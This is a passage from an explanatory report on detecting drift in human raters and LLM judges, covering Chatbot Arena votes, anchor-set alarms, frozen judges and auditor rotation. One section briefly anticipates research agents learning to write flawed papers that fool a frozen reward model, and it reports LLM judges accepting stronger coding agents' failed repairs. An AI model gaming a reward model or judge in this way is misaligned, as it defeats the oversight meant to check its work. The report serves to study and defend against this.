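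The choice of papers for re-rating can also create a false alarm or hide real drift. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) gives examples in which raters look more lenient, more severe or unchanged purely because of how someone selected the answers. For instance, a team might re-rate only its best-rated papers. If scores average 6 and have the reliability that Zhang and colleagues found, papers that first received a 9 will average about 7.8 the second time, because some of those 9s were too high by chance. The raters would seem more than a point stricter even though they hadn't changed. Re-rating a random sample of old papers avoids this.

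### Voters who became harder to please

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses a much larger dataset of 1,260,967 votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt and receive answers from two unnamed AI models. Visitors can vote for either answer, call it a tie or say that both are bad, and they learn the models' names only afterwards. All the votes in the dataset compare models that did not change, which were either dated versions that their developers had promised to keep fixed or models with published weights.

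When voters compared the same two models, the share who said "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. It rose in all fourteen pairs that received many votes both early and late, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Across all comparisons on the site, the share barely changed, from 19.4% in the first month to 20.6% in the last. But the models had improved a lot in that time. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against an average one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Voters' standards had therefore risen roughly as fast as the models had improved.

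The same pattern could appear if enthusiasts voted first and sceptics arrived later, so Chen and colleagues followed individual voters. Among the 24,508 who voted over a period of at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. When the same voter judged the same pair again more than a month later, the share rose by 2.30 points. Voters who arrived later were also stricter from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived. The records identify voters by network address, so some "voters" may be households or offices.

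A change in what people asked is harder to rule out. Although the models stayed fixed, most voters wrote new prompts, and harder prompts would produce worse answers. The records do not include the prompts, but they label each one by language, difficulty and other features. After Chen and colleagues controlled for these, the monthly rise was still 1.57 points. On easy English prompts with a single question, it was 1.30. The estimate for prompts that recurred often was similar, at 1.61, but too imprecise to rule out no change. The rise also persisted between updates to the website. Small unrecorded changes in the prompts may explain part of the trend, but they would have to affect many kinds of prompt and model in the same direction.

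### Stricter voters, same ranking

Chen and colleagues explain the votes with a threshold. A voter forms an impression of each answer's quality, q(A) and q(B), and has a minimum acceptable quality r. The voter chooses "both are bad" if

max(q(A), q(B)) < r

and otherwise tends to choose the better answer. If a voter rates two answers 6 and 4 and has a threshold of 5, the first answer wins. If the threshold rises to 7, the same voter rejects both, while still thinking that the first is better. A voter who reads more carefully and notices more faults would have the same effect on the votes, because q would fall while r stayed the same. The data cannot separate these two explanations.

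If only the threshold moved, voters should keep preferring the same models, and in 2024 they did. Among votes for one of the two answers, the stronger model's share changed by 0.00 points a month. Over the 7.4 months of 2024 data, the confidence interval includes total changes of at most 1.9 points in either direction, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The ranking was less stable in 2023, when the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months and then recovered about half of that. Those first months had few votes, on a small set of early models.

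The Duke study has a similar but weaker result. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much each of the eight criteria contributed to the researchers' overall scores and found no significant change in these weights between waves. They conclude that the researchers' priorities stayed stable while their leniency drifted. The drift in leniency is uncertain, because the control idea's average score may not have changed.

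### How unchanged pairs removed the shared drift

Every pair seemed to lose approval at a similar rate, so Chen and colleagues could measure the change on some pairs and remove it from others. For each of 18 unchanged models with many votes, they estimated how strict voters were each month using only pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted this estimate from that model's own results.

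For example, voters might reject both answers in 15% of one model's comparisons in January and 22% in April. If rejections rose by 6 points over the same months in pairs without that model, the corrected rise is 1 point. Before the correction, the rejection rate rose significantly for 17 of the 18 models, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. After it, the average was 0.19 points, and the rate rose significantly for three models and fell significantly for one. Anyone who looked at each model separately would have concluded that nearly all were getting worse.

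The correction worked even though voters' standards did not stay fixed, so it is useful for a frozen pool. If the pool re-rates some old papers whenever it rates new ones, the team can estimate how much stricter its members have become and adjust the new scores. Keeping the same people helps less than this correction, although it does remove changes in membership as a source of error.

The method does not show whether the shared change was a mistake. Chen and colleagues point out that if users' needs have grown, a current measure of satisfaction should reflect that, and they recommend reporting both the raw and the corrected figures. The method also assumes that ratings of the reference items change in the same way as ratings of the items under test. Re-rating only pragmatic interpretability papers, for example, would not reveal a change in how the raters saw ambitious ones.

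### Why a stable ranking of chatbots does not rule out lock-in

Both groups of researchers interpret their results as a change in how strict raters were, rather than in which items they preferred over others. Lock-in would show up as a changed ranking of rival approaches, and neither study tested for that. In the Duke study, each researcher in the main sample had only one control idea, so there was no ranking to compare. Scores from the 24 people who re-rated all seven ideas could have shown whether the ranking changed, but Zhang and colleagues report only the average change in those scores.

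Raters can also change their rankings without changing their criteria. A rater could give effectiveness the same weight for years and still raise the effectiveness score of sparse-circuit papers from 2 to 4 on the study's four-point scale, just from reading the pipeline's papers. That would move the ambitious school up the ranking.

The Arena result has a similar gap, because the stronger model's share combines all pairs. Suppose two pairs have equal numbers of votes, and the stronger model wins 65% of the votes in each. It writes long answers in the first pair and short ones in the second. If voters come to prefer long answers, its share might rise to 75% in the first pair and fall to 55% in the second. The combined share would still be 65%, even though voters' preferences had changed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their combined figure can hide such changes. To look for lock-in,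 a team would have to group the comparisons by school of research and check each group separately.

A change in rater strictness alone can alter the ranking that a reward model learns. Suppose a pipeline's papers are all equally good. In the first half of the year, 80% are pragmatic and 20% ambitious, and raters give every paper a 6. In the second half, the proportions reverse and the raters, now stricter, give every paper a 5. Across the year, pragmatic papers average 5.8 and ambitious papers 5.2. A reward model trained on these scores without their dates would learn to score pragmatic papers higher, although no rater preferred them.

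Training on comparisons avoids this error because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two papers' rewards, which a uniform change in strictness does not affect. Raters in a frozen pool should therefore compare pairs of papers, including pairs with one paper from each school, and give absolute scores only as a supplement. If the working raters judge the same pairs in the same month, the team can compare the two groups directly.

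Individual comparisons are noisy too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between two chatbot responses and repeated the choice three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. We would expect this rate if people had stable preferences but each choice matched the preference only 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The repeated choices were less consistent when people had first called one response only slightly better, and the researchers used only the clear preferences to test their models. Papers from rival schools may often be close calls, so a frozen pool would need many comparisons even if its members' preferences never changed.

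### Isolating and retaining the pool

Keeping a frozen pool of raters away from the pipeline's output may not be enough to keep their standards fixed. Among Chatbot Arena voters with no earlier recorded votes on the site, those who arrived later were stricter, probably because they had used better chatbots elsewhere. The study did not record what else they had used, and later arrivals may have differed from earlier ones in other ways. Still, raters who avoid a pipeline's papers could absorb its standards from colleagues, conference talks and other people's papers, so a later section considers judges kept away from AI text altogether.

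A short break before each rating session may not help much. Chatbot Arena chose which models each visitor saw, so Chen and colleagues could check whether seeing a strong model made a voter harsher in the next comparison. They found that it did not, which they take to suggest that standards build up slowly over many encounters. If the same is true of researchers, the pool would have to be isolated for months or years, and its members would fall behind their field. They might then praise an idea as original because they had missed the papers that already contained it, so an isolated pool is probably better at judging methods and evidence than at judging novelty.

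Keeping the pool together would also be difficult. Of the 41 faculty members who answered the first Duke survey, only 21 completed the second. At that rate, a team would have to recruit about 390 people for 200 to finish a second round. On Chatbot Arena, only 6% of the identifiers that voted on unchanged pairs were active for a month or more. Pay and a formal commitment would presumably improve retention in both cases, but the people who stay may still differ from those who leave. If pragmatists found the work less interesting and dropped out, the pool's average would shift towards the ambitious school even though no one had changed their mind. Comparing each person only with their own earlier ratings prevents this error, but it cannot show what the people who left would now think.

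The members who remain may also start to recognise the old papers. The Duke researchers saw their control idea only twice and did not know that they would see it again. Members who rated the same 50 papers every quarter would soon remember their answers, and their ratings would look more stable than their standards were. The team would need a large stock of old papers so that each member saw each paper only a few times.

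### Crediting raters who were right to change their minds

A frozen pool also needs a way to take in new evidence, because evidence can reverse a ranking. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) gave 43 researchers one idea each, written by either an AI system or a human expert, and the researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying it out. Beforehand, reviewers had given the AI ideas an average overall score of 5.4 out of 10 and the human ideas 4.6. Reviewers who saw the finished projects gave the AI ideas 3.4 and the human ideas 4.0.

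The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores. The human ideas now scored higher, and although that difference was not significant when each idea was counted once, the AI ideas had lost their clear lead. A frozen pool of raters that had to reproduce its first ranking would have kept favouring the AI ideas. Si and colleagues used new reviewers for the finished projects, so their study shows how evidence changed the ratings of ideas, but not whether any one person would have changed their mind.

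Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, tested whether reviewers stick to their first scores by having 108 researchers review a fake paper. Some first saw a version with a frozen animated chart, which made the paper's method appear to improve on the baseline by less than 2%. After these reviewers submitted their scores, the experimenters blamed a technical fault, showed them the working chart, in which the improvement was over 33%, and let them revise. Their revised scores were about the same as those of reviewers who had seen the working chart from the start, and the study found no significant sign of anchoring.

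Real disputes are rarely so clear. Liu and colleagues cite figures from a large machine-learning conference in 2016, where reviewers changed the scores in only 9.8% of reviews after the authors replied. Some of those replies may have deserved no change, but the figures don't show how many. Together with the experiment, they suggest that experts can fully revise a rating when a correction is plain, but that raters in a pool may need the evidence in a form that is hard to dispute.

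A team could try to separate evidence from drift by randomly splitting the raters in half when an old paper comes up for re-rating. One half would see only the paper, and the other would also see a file of later results. For the sparse-circuit paper, the file would include the hidden fault that the method later helped to find. If the first half's average rating rose from 5.0 to 5.3 and the second half's rose from 5.0 to 7.1, the team could attribute about 1.8 points to the new results and treat the other 0.3 as possible drift. If both averages rose to 7, something other than the file would have changed the ratings, such as news of the results or exposure to the pipeline's papers.

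Nobody has tried this design on a research pipeline. If scores varied as much as those at Duke, detecting a one-point difference between the halves on a single paper would take about 80 raters per half. The team would also have to decide in advance which results go into the file, and include failed replications as well as successful ones. Otherwise, whoever compiled the file could steer the pool towards the favoured school.

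The split shows that the file changed people's ratings, but a persuasive file could still be misleading. Members who change a paper's score could therefore also predict the outcome of a test that no one has run yet, such as whether the method will find a fault that another team has planted in a model. If their revised views predict such results better than their old ones, they deserve credit for changing their minds, and the pipeline could update its reference ratings instead of treating every departure from the original ratings as an error.

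## Keeping the same test items: anchor sets that detect a changed judge

A team can keep a fixed set of papers, called an anchor set, instead of keeping the same raters. If the current judge's scores for those papers shift and stay shifted, the judge has changed. This works well for LLM judges and reward models because they do not retain their earlier answers and each extra score costs little.

Most of the evidence comes from two single-author preprints on LLM judges, neither of which deals with research papers or human raters. *Who Drifted* (Yitao Li, 2026) addresses companies that use an LLM judge to monitor a product such as a chatbot. If the average score falls, either the product has become worse or the supplier has changed the model behind the judge. The same ambiguity arises in a research pipeline when scores for one school's papers rise.

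### Betting that the judge has changed

Li's method starts with an anchor set of items that people have scored from 0 to 1. The judge scores all of them before monitoring begins. After that, the current judge re-scores one randomly chosen anchor after every few new items. If y is the judge's latest score for an anchor and h is the stored human score, the gap statistic is

g = (y − h + 1) / 2

Adding 1 and halving keeps g between 0 and 1, and 0.5 means the judge and the people agree. The baseline q is the average of g across the whole set when monitoring began.

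The evidence that the judge has become more lenient starts at 1, and each re-scored anchor multiplies it by

1 + λ × (g − q)

where λ is the size of a bet, chosen using only earlier anchors. A second running total uses q − g and grows if the judge becomes stricter. While the judge stays the same, g averages q, so the multiplier averages 1. The total then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. Someone who starts with £1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching £40, however long they play. With two totals, the chance that either one ever reaches 40 by luck is at most 2 in 40, or 5%. The general threshold is 2R/α, where R is the number of criteria the judge scores and α is the risk of a false alarm that the team accepts.

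Suppose every anchor has a human score of 0.6 and the judge also gave each one 0.6 at the start, so q is 0.5. After an update, the judge gives them 0.8. The gap statistic rises to 0.6, and with λ set at 1, each anchor multiplies the evidence by 1.1. The evidence reaches 37.4 after 38 anchors and 41.1 after 39, crossing the threshold of 40. If the judge re-scores one anchor after every five new papers, the alarm comes about 195 papers after the update.

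Real scores are noisier, and an anchor that scores below the baseline reduces the accumulated evidence. Smaller changes also take longer to detect. If the judge's scores rose by only 0.07, each anchor would multiply the evidence by 1.035, and it would take 108 anchors to trigger the alarm. A larger bet would trigger the alarm sooner but lose more evidence whenever an anchor scored below the baseline.

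### False alarms from checking too often

A simpler method is to run an ordinary significance test on the recent anchor scores every time a new one arrives. Each test has a small chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows with every test. The school-assessment rule in the previous section, which stops scoring when a t statistic passes 1.5 in either direction, has the same weakness if a team uses it repeatedly. Applied to a fresh sample every month, it would have more than an 80% chance of stopping a pipeline at least once a year, even if the judge never changed.

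Li compared three alarm rules on the same sequences of anchor scores. The repeated z-test used a 5% significance level. For the Page–Hinkley test, an established change-detection method, Li set the threshold in advance using 60 sequences without any change. The results below are for chatbot answers, with 60 simulated sequences per condition.

| Alarm rule | False alarms when nothing changed (%) | New judge model detected (%) | Stricter prompt detected (%) |
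|---|---|---|---|
| Betting on anchors | 3 | 97 | 97 |
| Repeated z-test | 75 | 73 | 73 |
| Page–Hinkley test | 8 | 8 | 65 |

The z-test's detection rates are low because 16 of its 60 alarms came before the judge changed. When it did detect a real change, it typically took 130 to 138 items, compared with 370 to 498 for the betting rule. A team that uses the betting rule therefore waits longer for an alarm but can trust it when it comes.

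The guarantee against false alarms depends on knowing the original judge's average exactly. That was possible in these simulations because Li replayed stored scores, so an unchanged judge always gave the same scores. A live LLM judge often gives different answers to the same question, which makes a baseline from a single pass slightly wrong. Over a long enough run, even a slight error could cause a false alarm. A team could reduce the error by having the judge score every anchor several times at the start. It would also need to decide how large a change is worth stopping for, because the rule as written will eventually respond to shifts too small to matter.

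### Was it the judge or the work?

In the main experiments, each simulated sequence contained 1,200 items, and the judge changed after the first 300. The judge re-scored one of 200 anchors after every five items. In one test of a real change, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, which raised average scores on most criteria by 0.02 to 0.07. The anchor alarm sounded in all 60 sequences, typically about 100 anchors after the change. The table gives 97% because two of those alarms appear to have come early, by chance. All 60 sequences used the same dataset and the same replacement, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would handle other updates. On a second dataset, of text summaries, the same replacement set off the alarm in 50 of 60 sequences.

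Detection depended heavily on the number of anchors and how often the judge re-scored them. With 50 anchors and one re-scoring for every 20 items, the alarm sounded in only 4 of 60 sequences on either dataset.

An anchor alarm shows that the judge has changed, but not whether a simultaneous alarm about product quality is real. Li tested this with a stricter prompt that told the same judge to reserve the top mark for flawless work. Most scores fell, so a separate monitor of product quality could raise an alarm even though the product was no worse. Li's solution is a guard window. If the quality alarm comes first, the team waits for a set number of further items, and if the anchor alarm follows within that window, the team attributes the quality alarm to the judge.

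With a window of 50 items, the rule wrongly identified the product as the cause in 29 of 120 sequences. These errors fell to 18 with a window of 150 items and 10 with 300, leaving 110 correct attributions. On the summaries, where the strict prompt lowered scores further and the anchor alarm was faster, all 120 attributions were correct. (The paper's text gives 240, but its table contains 120.) In half of these sequences the product had also become worse, and "judge" still counts as the correct answer. The rule can therefore show a team when to stop trusting its scores, which is enough to trigger a circuit breaker, but the team still has to check separately whether the work has changed.

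The perfect attribution for the new judge model is weaker evidence than it looks. That judge was more lenient, and the quality monitor responds only to falling scores, so it could hardly have attributed the change to the product. To detect lock-in, a pipeline would also need to monitor for rising scores, because the scores of a favoured school's papers would rise.

A sparse anchor set can do harm by making a change in the judge look like a change in the product. When Li lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 and used only 50 anchors at the slower rate, the quality alarm usually went off long before the anchor alarm, and the rule wrongly attributed 48 of 60 judge-only changes to the product. A pipeline with too few anchors could likewise attribute a more lenient judge's higher scores to progress by its agents.

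The full set-up cost about 64% as much as having the main judge score every item. A cheap model scored everything, the main judge scored a 30% sample, and the anchors accounted for 20 of those percentage points. The quality monitor still caught only 41 of 60 real declines in the chatbot answers, and a version costing 21% missed most of them. These figures exclude paying people to rate the anchors, which would probably be the larger expense for research papers; the later section on throughput has the calculation.

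### How school tests check their scorers

Scorers of the US school assessment also re-mark old answers to detect drift, sometimes many years later. NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items* covers reading answers from 2012 that scorers marked again in 2020. NCES calls these old answers "trend responses". Unlike Li, it uses "anchor papers" to mean the example answers that teach scorers the standard.

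NCES sets the tolerance for each question according to how much scorers agreed with each other the first time. Agreement between old and new marks should be within 8 percent of that earlier agreement on questions worth two or three points, and within 10 percent on longer questions. For a complex writing task marked on six points, 60 percent exact agreement is acceptable. To apply this to research papers, a pipeline's designers would measure how much the original raters disagreed with each other before deciding how much disagreement with them should stop the pipeline.

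Scorers also receive frequent corrections. According to NCES (2007), teams generally scored a calibration set after any break longer than fifteen minutes. For trend questions, the set consisted of old answers with their earlier scores. If agreement still fell out of range, the team's trainer and a subject specialist looked for the cause (NCES, *Scoring Monitoring*, 2008). The cause might be the training itself or a few scorers who needed more guidance.

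Liao (2019), in *Equating a Mixed-Format Test*, studied ways of putting two versions of a test on the same scale when both contain some of the same written questions. Relying on the old marks without having current scorers re-mark the answers produced large errors. A team that compared this year's average rating with last year's without re-rating any old papers would risk the same problem.

Re-marking can still mislead if the old answers were chosen by their original scores, as the previous section explained. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, showed that choosing them this way can distort the rate of exact agreement as well as the usual t statistic. Donoghue and Sgammato tested a correction that needs two independent marks from the first occasion. Suppose answers that one rater first gave a 9 received an average of 7.8 from a second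 rater on that occasion. If today's raters also give them an average of 7.8, strictness has not changed. An average of 7.0 would mean that raters had become stricter by 0.8 points, whereas comparing it directly with the original 9 would suggest a fall of 2 points.

In Donoghue and Sgammato's simulations, the corrected tests raised false alarms only about 2% of the time on average, while the usual test raised far too many when the sample contained equal numbers of answers at each score. A research team would therefore benefit from collecting at least two ratings of every anchor paper at the start. Li's baseline solves a similar problem for LLM judges by comparing the judge's current gap from the human scores with its earlier gap.

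NCES uses school tests to find out whether this year's pupils read better than earlier ones, so any departure from the old scoring standard is a mistake. In research, a rater may depart from the old standard because they have learned something. Regularly correcting raters against old papers would keep their scores steady, but it would also train them to ignore new evidence.

### A stable judge facing new work

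Even a judge that never changes can become less accurate when the work it judges changes. Jiapeng Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, measured this using 35 public configurations of one coding agent, which differed mainly in their language model, and the repairs they proposed for 250 real software problems. Running each project's tests showed whether a repair worked. Three LLM judges saw the problem and the repair, but not the test results, and decided whether the repair had succeeded. Before collecting their verdicts, Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions, which gave 60 comparisons across the three judges.

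In 32 of the 60 comparisons, the judge's errors differed enough between the two versions to detectably bias the comparison. In simulations of judges whose errors did not depend on the version, this happened in about 1% of comparisons. The judges accepted between 40% and 66% of failed repairs from a typical configuration, and this error was most common for the strongest systems. On the same problems, they accepted failed repairs from the better half of the configurations 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. The judges showed the same tendency with eight configurations of a second coding agent.

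An anchor set made of old repairs could not reveal this, because the judge's behaviour on those repairs need not change. Jiapeng Li summarises that anchors certify a judge's stability, not its validity on the outputs a team is comparing. In an automated research pipeline, the problem would probably grow with training, as agents learned to write flawed papers that look sound. A frozen reward model would give every anchor the same score throughout, so the anchors would not trigger an alarm even as the agents overoptimised against the model.

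Reusing old measurements of a judge's accuracy makes matters worse. A standard correction estimates the true success rate as

(share accepted − false acceptance rate) / (true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate)

Suppose the old version's repairs succeed 40% of the time, and a judge accepts 90% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones, or 72% overall. The new version's repairs succeed 50% of the time, but its failures are more convincing. The judge still accepts 90% of the good repairs but now accepts 70% of the bad ones, or 80% overall. The raw score rises by 8 points, close to the true improvement of 10. Correcting the new score with the old error rates gives a success rate of (0.80 − 0.60) / 0.30, or about 67%, and an apparent improvement of 27 points. The correction divides by 0.30, so it more than triples the effect of a small change in the judge's errors.

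Reusing the old version's error rates made 59 of the study's 60 comparisons less accurate and raised their average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Some of the increase comes from sampling noise, which the correction also magnifies, but with simulated judges whose error rates stayed constant, the error rose less than twofold on average. The exact size of the increase is uncertain because the judges separated good repairs from bad so poorly that the correction broke down for at least one comparison in about a quarter of the resampled datasets. For a fourth judge, which stopped responding partway through, the error rose only from 3.5 to 5.2 points on the repairs it assessed.

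The damage was milder for decisions about which version to release. The judges confidently declared eight upgrades that the tests could not confirm and missed three that the tests supported, but they never confidently preferred a version that the tests showed to be worse. A customer-service dataset did contain such a reversal. One judge penalised an agent for calling a tool and answering the customer in the same turn, which the written policy forbade but the official reward did not count. On the retail tasks, that agent scored 9 points better than its rival under the official reward but 18 points worse under the judge. Judges of research could make the same kind of mistake if one school's papers habitually broke a rule unrelated to whether their results were right.

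The reference labels are imperfect too, because the software tests behind them reject some good repairs and accept some bad ones. No human reviewers had checked the disputed cases when the preprint appeared. Li registered the study's plan in a private repository, so outsiders cannot confirm when it was written.

Li advises keeping anchors to detect a changed judge, but auditing a random sample of current outputs for each new version. The judge's scores barely reduce the number of checks this audit needs. With 80 audited problems, using the scores narrowed the uncertainty in a comparison by only about 5%. Software teams can audit by running tests, but an alignment pipeline would often have to ask people, so it needs human judgment from outside the loop as well as anchors.

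### Anchors for rival schools

Yitao Li's anchor set detects when a judge's average score has moved, but an average can hide opposite changes for two schools, as with the combined Chatbot Arena figures. Li acknowledges that pooling the anchors makes the method weak at detecting changes confined to one topic.

Matched pairs would solve this, though nobody has tried the method on research papers. Each pair would contain one paper from each school, on similar problems, that the original raters considered equally good. The current judge would pick the better paper, and the team would bet on whether its choices had begun to favour one school. Suppose the judge originally chose ambitious papers half the time. A bet could multiply the evidence by 1.4 when it chose the ambitious paper and by 0.6 when it chose the pragmatic one. These multipliers average to 1 if the judge hasn't changed. If the judge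 came to choose ambitious papers 70% of the time, the evidence would reach 40 after about 45 pairs. A shift to 60% would take about 180 pairs, even with multipliers chosen to suit that shift.

The original ratings should come from before the pipeline began, since later raters may already have absorbed its standards. They should also come from both schools, and the team should store each person's ratings separately, because an average would hide who disagreed. Old ratings would still contain the first raters' mistakes, and Li's baseline would add to the problem, because it includes any bias the judge has at the start and detects only later changes. A team should therefore compare the judge's choices with the human ratings before monitoring starts, and repair or reject a judge that already favours one school.

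The team would have to keep the choice of pairs and their ratings secret. If they leaked into a reward model's training data, the model could learn to reproduce the stored answers while its judgments of other papers shifted. Published papers cannot be hidden, and a language model may already have learned the reputation of a famous one, such as the sparse-circuit paper. Little-known papers or unpublished drafts would make better anchors. The team could mix the pairs in with new work so that human raters wouldn't know which papers were the test.

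Some anchor items will have to be removed when later evidence overturns their ratings, because otherwise a judge that rightly followed the evidence would trigger the alarm. Li suggests having people periodically relabel the anchors under the current standard. That makes sense for a chatbot, but it would be self-defeating for detecting lock-in, because the new labels would come from the people whose standards were in question.

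A safer rule would retire a pair only after a result from outside the loop, such as a failed replication or a confirmed prediction. The people who decide should not know how the current judge scores that pair, or they could remove the very items that would show the judge had changed. Similarly, Donoghue and Sgammato note that testing bodies may, in extreme cases, have to drop a question when its scoring has changed. The research team should keep a public count of retired pairs and which school each decision favoured. If nearly all the decisions favour the school already winning, outsiders should review them before training continues.

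After each retirement, the team would recalculate the baseline from the original judge's stored choices on the remaining pairs and restart the evidence at 1. It should not use the current judge's choices, because resetting the baseline to them after every alarm would accept each shift. The judge could then move from choosing ambitious papers 50% of the time to 70% and then to 90%, with an alarm at every step and no correction.

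## Replacing raters on a schedule: the record of compulsory auditor rotation

An anchor set can reveal that raters have changed, but someone then has to decide whether to replace them, and the people in charge may prefer the raters' new standard. Rotation removes that decision by replacing raters on fixed dates, whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. Some financial auditors have worked under such rules for decades. They check a company's accounts on behalf of its shareholders, but the company pays them, and they may deal with the same managers year after year. Many countries therefore make auditors leave before they grow too close to those managers.

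### Changing the firm or only the partner

Each audit has a lead partner, the senior accountant responsible for it. When only the partner rotates, a colleague from the same firm takes over and usually keeps the firm's methods, the old working papers and most of the team. Rotating the firm brings in an entirely new team from a competitor.

EU Regulation 537/2014 requires both audit firms and individual audit partners to rotate at listed companies and other "public-interest entities". The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, requires only partners to rotate.

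| Rule | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Longest term for an audit firm | 10 years | No limit |
| Break before the firm can return | 4 years | None |
| Longest term for the lead partner | 7 years | 5 years |
| Break before the partner can return | 3 years | 5 years |

EU countries can set shorter terms. They can also let a firm stay for up to 20 years if the company holds a public tender, or 24 if a second firm audits the accounts jointly. The US markets regulator, the SEC (2003), allowed some less involved partners seven years instead of five.

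Both systems count an auditor's relationship with the client, not just the current contract. In the EU, other members of a firm's international network cannot take over the audit during the firm's four-year break, and years served by a firm it has merged with count towards its limit. In the US, when a lead partner changes audit firms and keeps the same client, the years at the old firm still count, according to an official answer reproduced by PwC (2003). A research pipeline would need a similar rule, because a rater who had spent three years reading its papers as an employee would not gain a fresh view by returning as a consultant.

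### What rotation costs

Congress considered compulsory firm rotation in 2002 but first asked its auditing agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), to study it. GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003) surveyed the 97 US accounting firms with ten or more publicly registered clients and a sample of the largest companies, and received replies from 74 firms and 201 chief financial officers. The companies had kept the same auditor for 22 years on average.

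Most audit firms expected a first-year audit to cost 21% to 39% more than a repeat audit, because the new team has to learn how the company works. They expected marketing to add 6% to 11% of the first-year fee. Companies expected to spend another 1% to 14% of that fee on choosing the auditor and 11% to 39% on helping the new team settle in. These three additions total 18% to 64% of the first-year fee. The full first-year cost is therefore 1.43 times the cost of a repeat audit at the low end (1.21 × 1.18) and 2.28 times at the high end (1.39 × 1.64), so GAO put the extra cost at 43% to 128%.

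Changing auditors every ten years was forecast to add 4% to 13% to a company's average yearly audit cost, and changing every five years 9% to 26%. The large companies that GAO checked could easily have afforded this, since they spent only about 0.04% of their operating costs on audit fees. The forecasts came partly from accounting firms that stood to lose long-standing clients.

Since 1975, Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms after at most nine years. Cameran, Marra and Pettinicchio (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation*, found that incoming auditors worked 17% more hours than normal in the first year but charged 16% less, so they earned about 28% less per hour. First-year fees alone understate the cost of rotation, because fees later rose above the normal level by more than enough to recover the discount, and outgoing firms charged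 7% extra in their final year.

### First-year errors

About 79% of the accounting firms and companies in GAO's surveys thought changing audit firms raised the risk of a failed audit in the early years. Most of those with a view said a new team needed at least two or three years to know a company well.

In 2012, Dutch lawmakers adopted a national rule requiring listed companies to rotate audit firms, and many companies changed auditors early to prepare for it. The government replaced the rule with the EU's in 2015, by which time these companies had already switched. De Jong, Hijink and in ’t Veld (2020), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation for Listed Companies*, examined company reports for 2012 to 2016 and found a higher probability of errors in first-year audits. They suggest that discounts for large, prestigious clients may have made this worse. Because companies chose when to switch, those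 that did so early may have differed from those that waited.

A new auditor can also uncover errors that the previous one missed. The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 forced its clients to find new auditors, so GAO checked which large companies later had to correct their published accounts. In 2001, 10.7% of companies that changed auditors corrected their accounts because of error or fraud, compared with 2.5% of the others. In 2002, the figures were 3.9% and 1.2%.

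These percentages correspond to very few companies, three of the 28 that changed auditors in 2001 and eight of the 204 that did so in 2002. For most corrections, GAO could not tell who found the mistake or whether they found it before the auditor changed. Andersen's former clients may also have faced closer scrutiny than other companies.

### Do audits get better?

*Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule* (Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio, 2020) compares rotation of audit partners with rotation of audit firms when Italy required both. It uses 1,100 yearly accounts of Italian companies from 2006 to 2012. The companies changed audit partners 150 times, and in 76 of those cases the audit firm changed too.

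Nobody can observe audit quality directly, so the researchers looked for signs that managers had adjusted their profits. One measure used working capital, which is roughly what a company holds in stock and is owed by customers, minus its short-term bills. If working capital is WC and sales are S, the unexplained part in year t is

|WC(t) − WC(t−1) × S(t)/S(t−1)|

Suppose working capital was 10% of a company's assets last year and sales have since risen by 20%. We would expect working capital to be about 12% of assets now. If it is 16%, the unexplained gap is 4 percentage points, close to the median in the study. A large gap can have innocent causes, but it can also mean that managers booked sales too early.

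The statistical model included one variable for any change of partner and another for changes that also involved a new firm, so the second captured only the extra effect of changing firms. The three measures of this kind were 26% to 36% lower after a partner change, which suggests better audits. Changing the firm as well brought no further improvement. Share prices followed reported profits more closely after a partner change but less closely after a firm change, which Horton and colleagues interpret as investors seeing a net cost in firm rotation.

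Partner rotation may work only where firms rotate too. Partners in Italy knew that a competitor would eventually take over the audit and could expose their mistakes. A partner whose only successors are colleagues has less to fear, because a colleague who exposed an old error would embarrass their own firm. Italy has never had partner rotation alone, so the study could not test whether it would be enough.

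The US has only partner rotation, and Horton and colleagues cite two US studies of it. One found little sign that it improved audits. The other found more corrections to published accounts after partner changes, which suggests new partners were catching old errors.

An auditor may also behave differently once the client can no longer reappoint them. Before 2006, Italian companies hired audit firms for three-year terms and could renew twice. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2016) found that audit quality was highest in the third term. Zanella's article about the study, *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation*, attributes this to the firms trying to win reappointment in the first two terms. But the firms also knew their clients better by the third term, and the data cannot separate the two explanations.

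Evidence from the EU reform looks quite different. Since 2017, auditors there have had to publish their "key audit matters", the issues that needed most attention in each audit. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, compared these lists from year to year in 6,103 yearly reports from 29 European countries between 2018 and 2022. The topics changed considerably when a new firm arrived but hardly at all when only the partner changed. One likely reason is that firms standardise their work, so partners from the same firm tend to check the same things. The effect of changing firms appeared only in the year of the change.

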